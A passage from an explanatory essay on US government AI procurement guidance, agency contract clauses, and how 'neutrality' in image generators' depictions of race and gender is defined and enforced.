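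Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that included the principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes objections to the draft from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. The version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually.

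The new clause still lets the government test models for "bias", "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. The Pentagon has kept closer to the order. In a memo of 20 October, it gave its buyers template language for enforcing the principles and said that compliance is mandatory, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

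### Whose norm is neutral

The companies and the government disagree less about historical pictures than one might expect from the argument over Gemini. Google apologised for its pictures, and OpenAI tests whether its pictures of the founding fathers match the historical record. The dispute is mainly about prompts like "a person" or "a doctor", for which the order's principles give little guidance. Someone who asks for a picture of a person isn't usually seeking factual information, so the principle of truth-seeking hardly applies, which leaves only neutrality.

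The government and OpenAI each describe their own standard as unbiased. The order calls for neutral tools and treats "manipulation of racial or sexual representation" as part of an ideology. OpenAI said its 2022 change made the images more accurate, and its 2025 document equates a wider range of people with less bias. ChatGPT has called a third standard neutral. In *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, Snyder asked the chatbot to explain its assumptions about race and gender, and it often described white or male figures as "neutral" choices. A chatbot's account of its own pictures is poor evidence of what caused them, but these answers show that "neutral" can easily come to mean "most common in the data".

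Developers change the mix of people a model draws even when they aren't thinking about it, so neutrality can't be defined as leaving the model alone. OpenAI found that filtering the training data for DALL·E 2 had created or amplified demographic biases. Its DALL·E 3 document explains that women were over-represented in the sexual images the filters caught, so strict filters made the model less likely to draw women. A developer who filtered nothing would avoid that effect but would still influence the mix by choosing where to collect pictures.

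The order's ban also covers only what developers do intentionally. Suppose one company's generator gives light skin to 90% of the people it draws because of its training photographs. A second company notices the same skew in its own generator and adds an instruction to vary skin tone. Only the second company has made a deliberate choice about race, so only it risks violating the ban. On Kelly's account of bias, the first company's generator could be just as biased.

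The government has a practical reason to focus on intentions, since an official can read a system prompt but can't easily trace the influence of billions of photographs. A hidden instruction to draw only white people, given for ideological reasons, would also violate the wording.

The order tells the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing their system prompts or other documents. On one reading, a company could therefore keep an instruction to vary skin tone as long as users could easily find out about it. As with the targets that Nizam and Davis ask users to declare, disclosure would show which standard a company had chosen, but not whether it was the right one.
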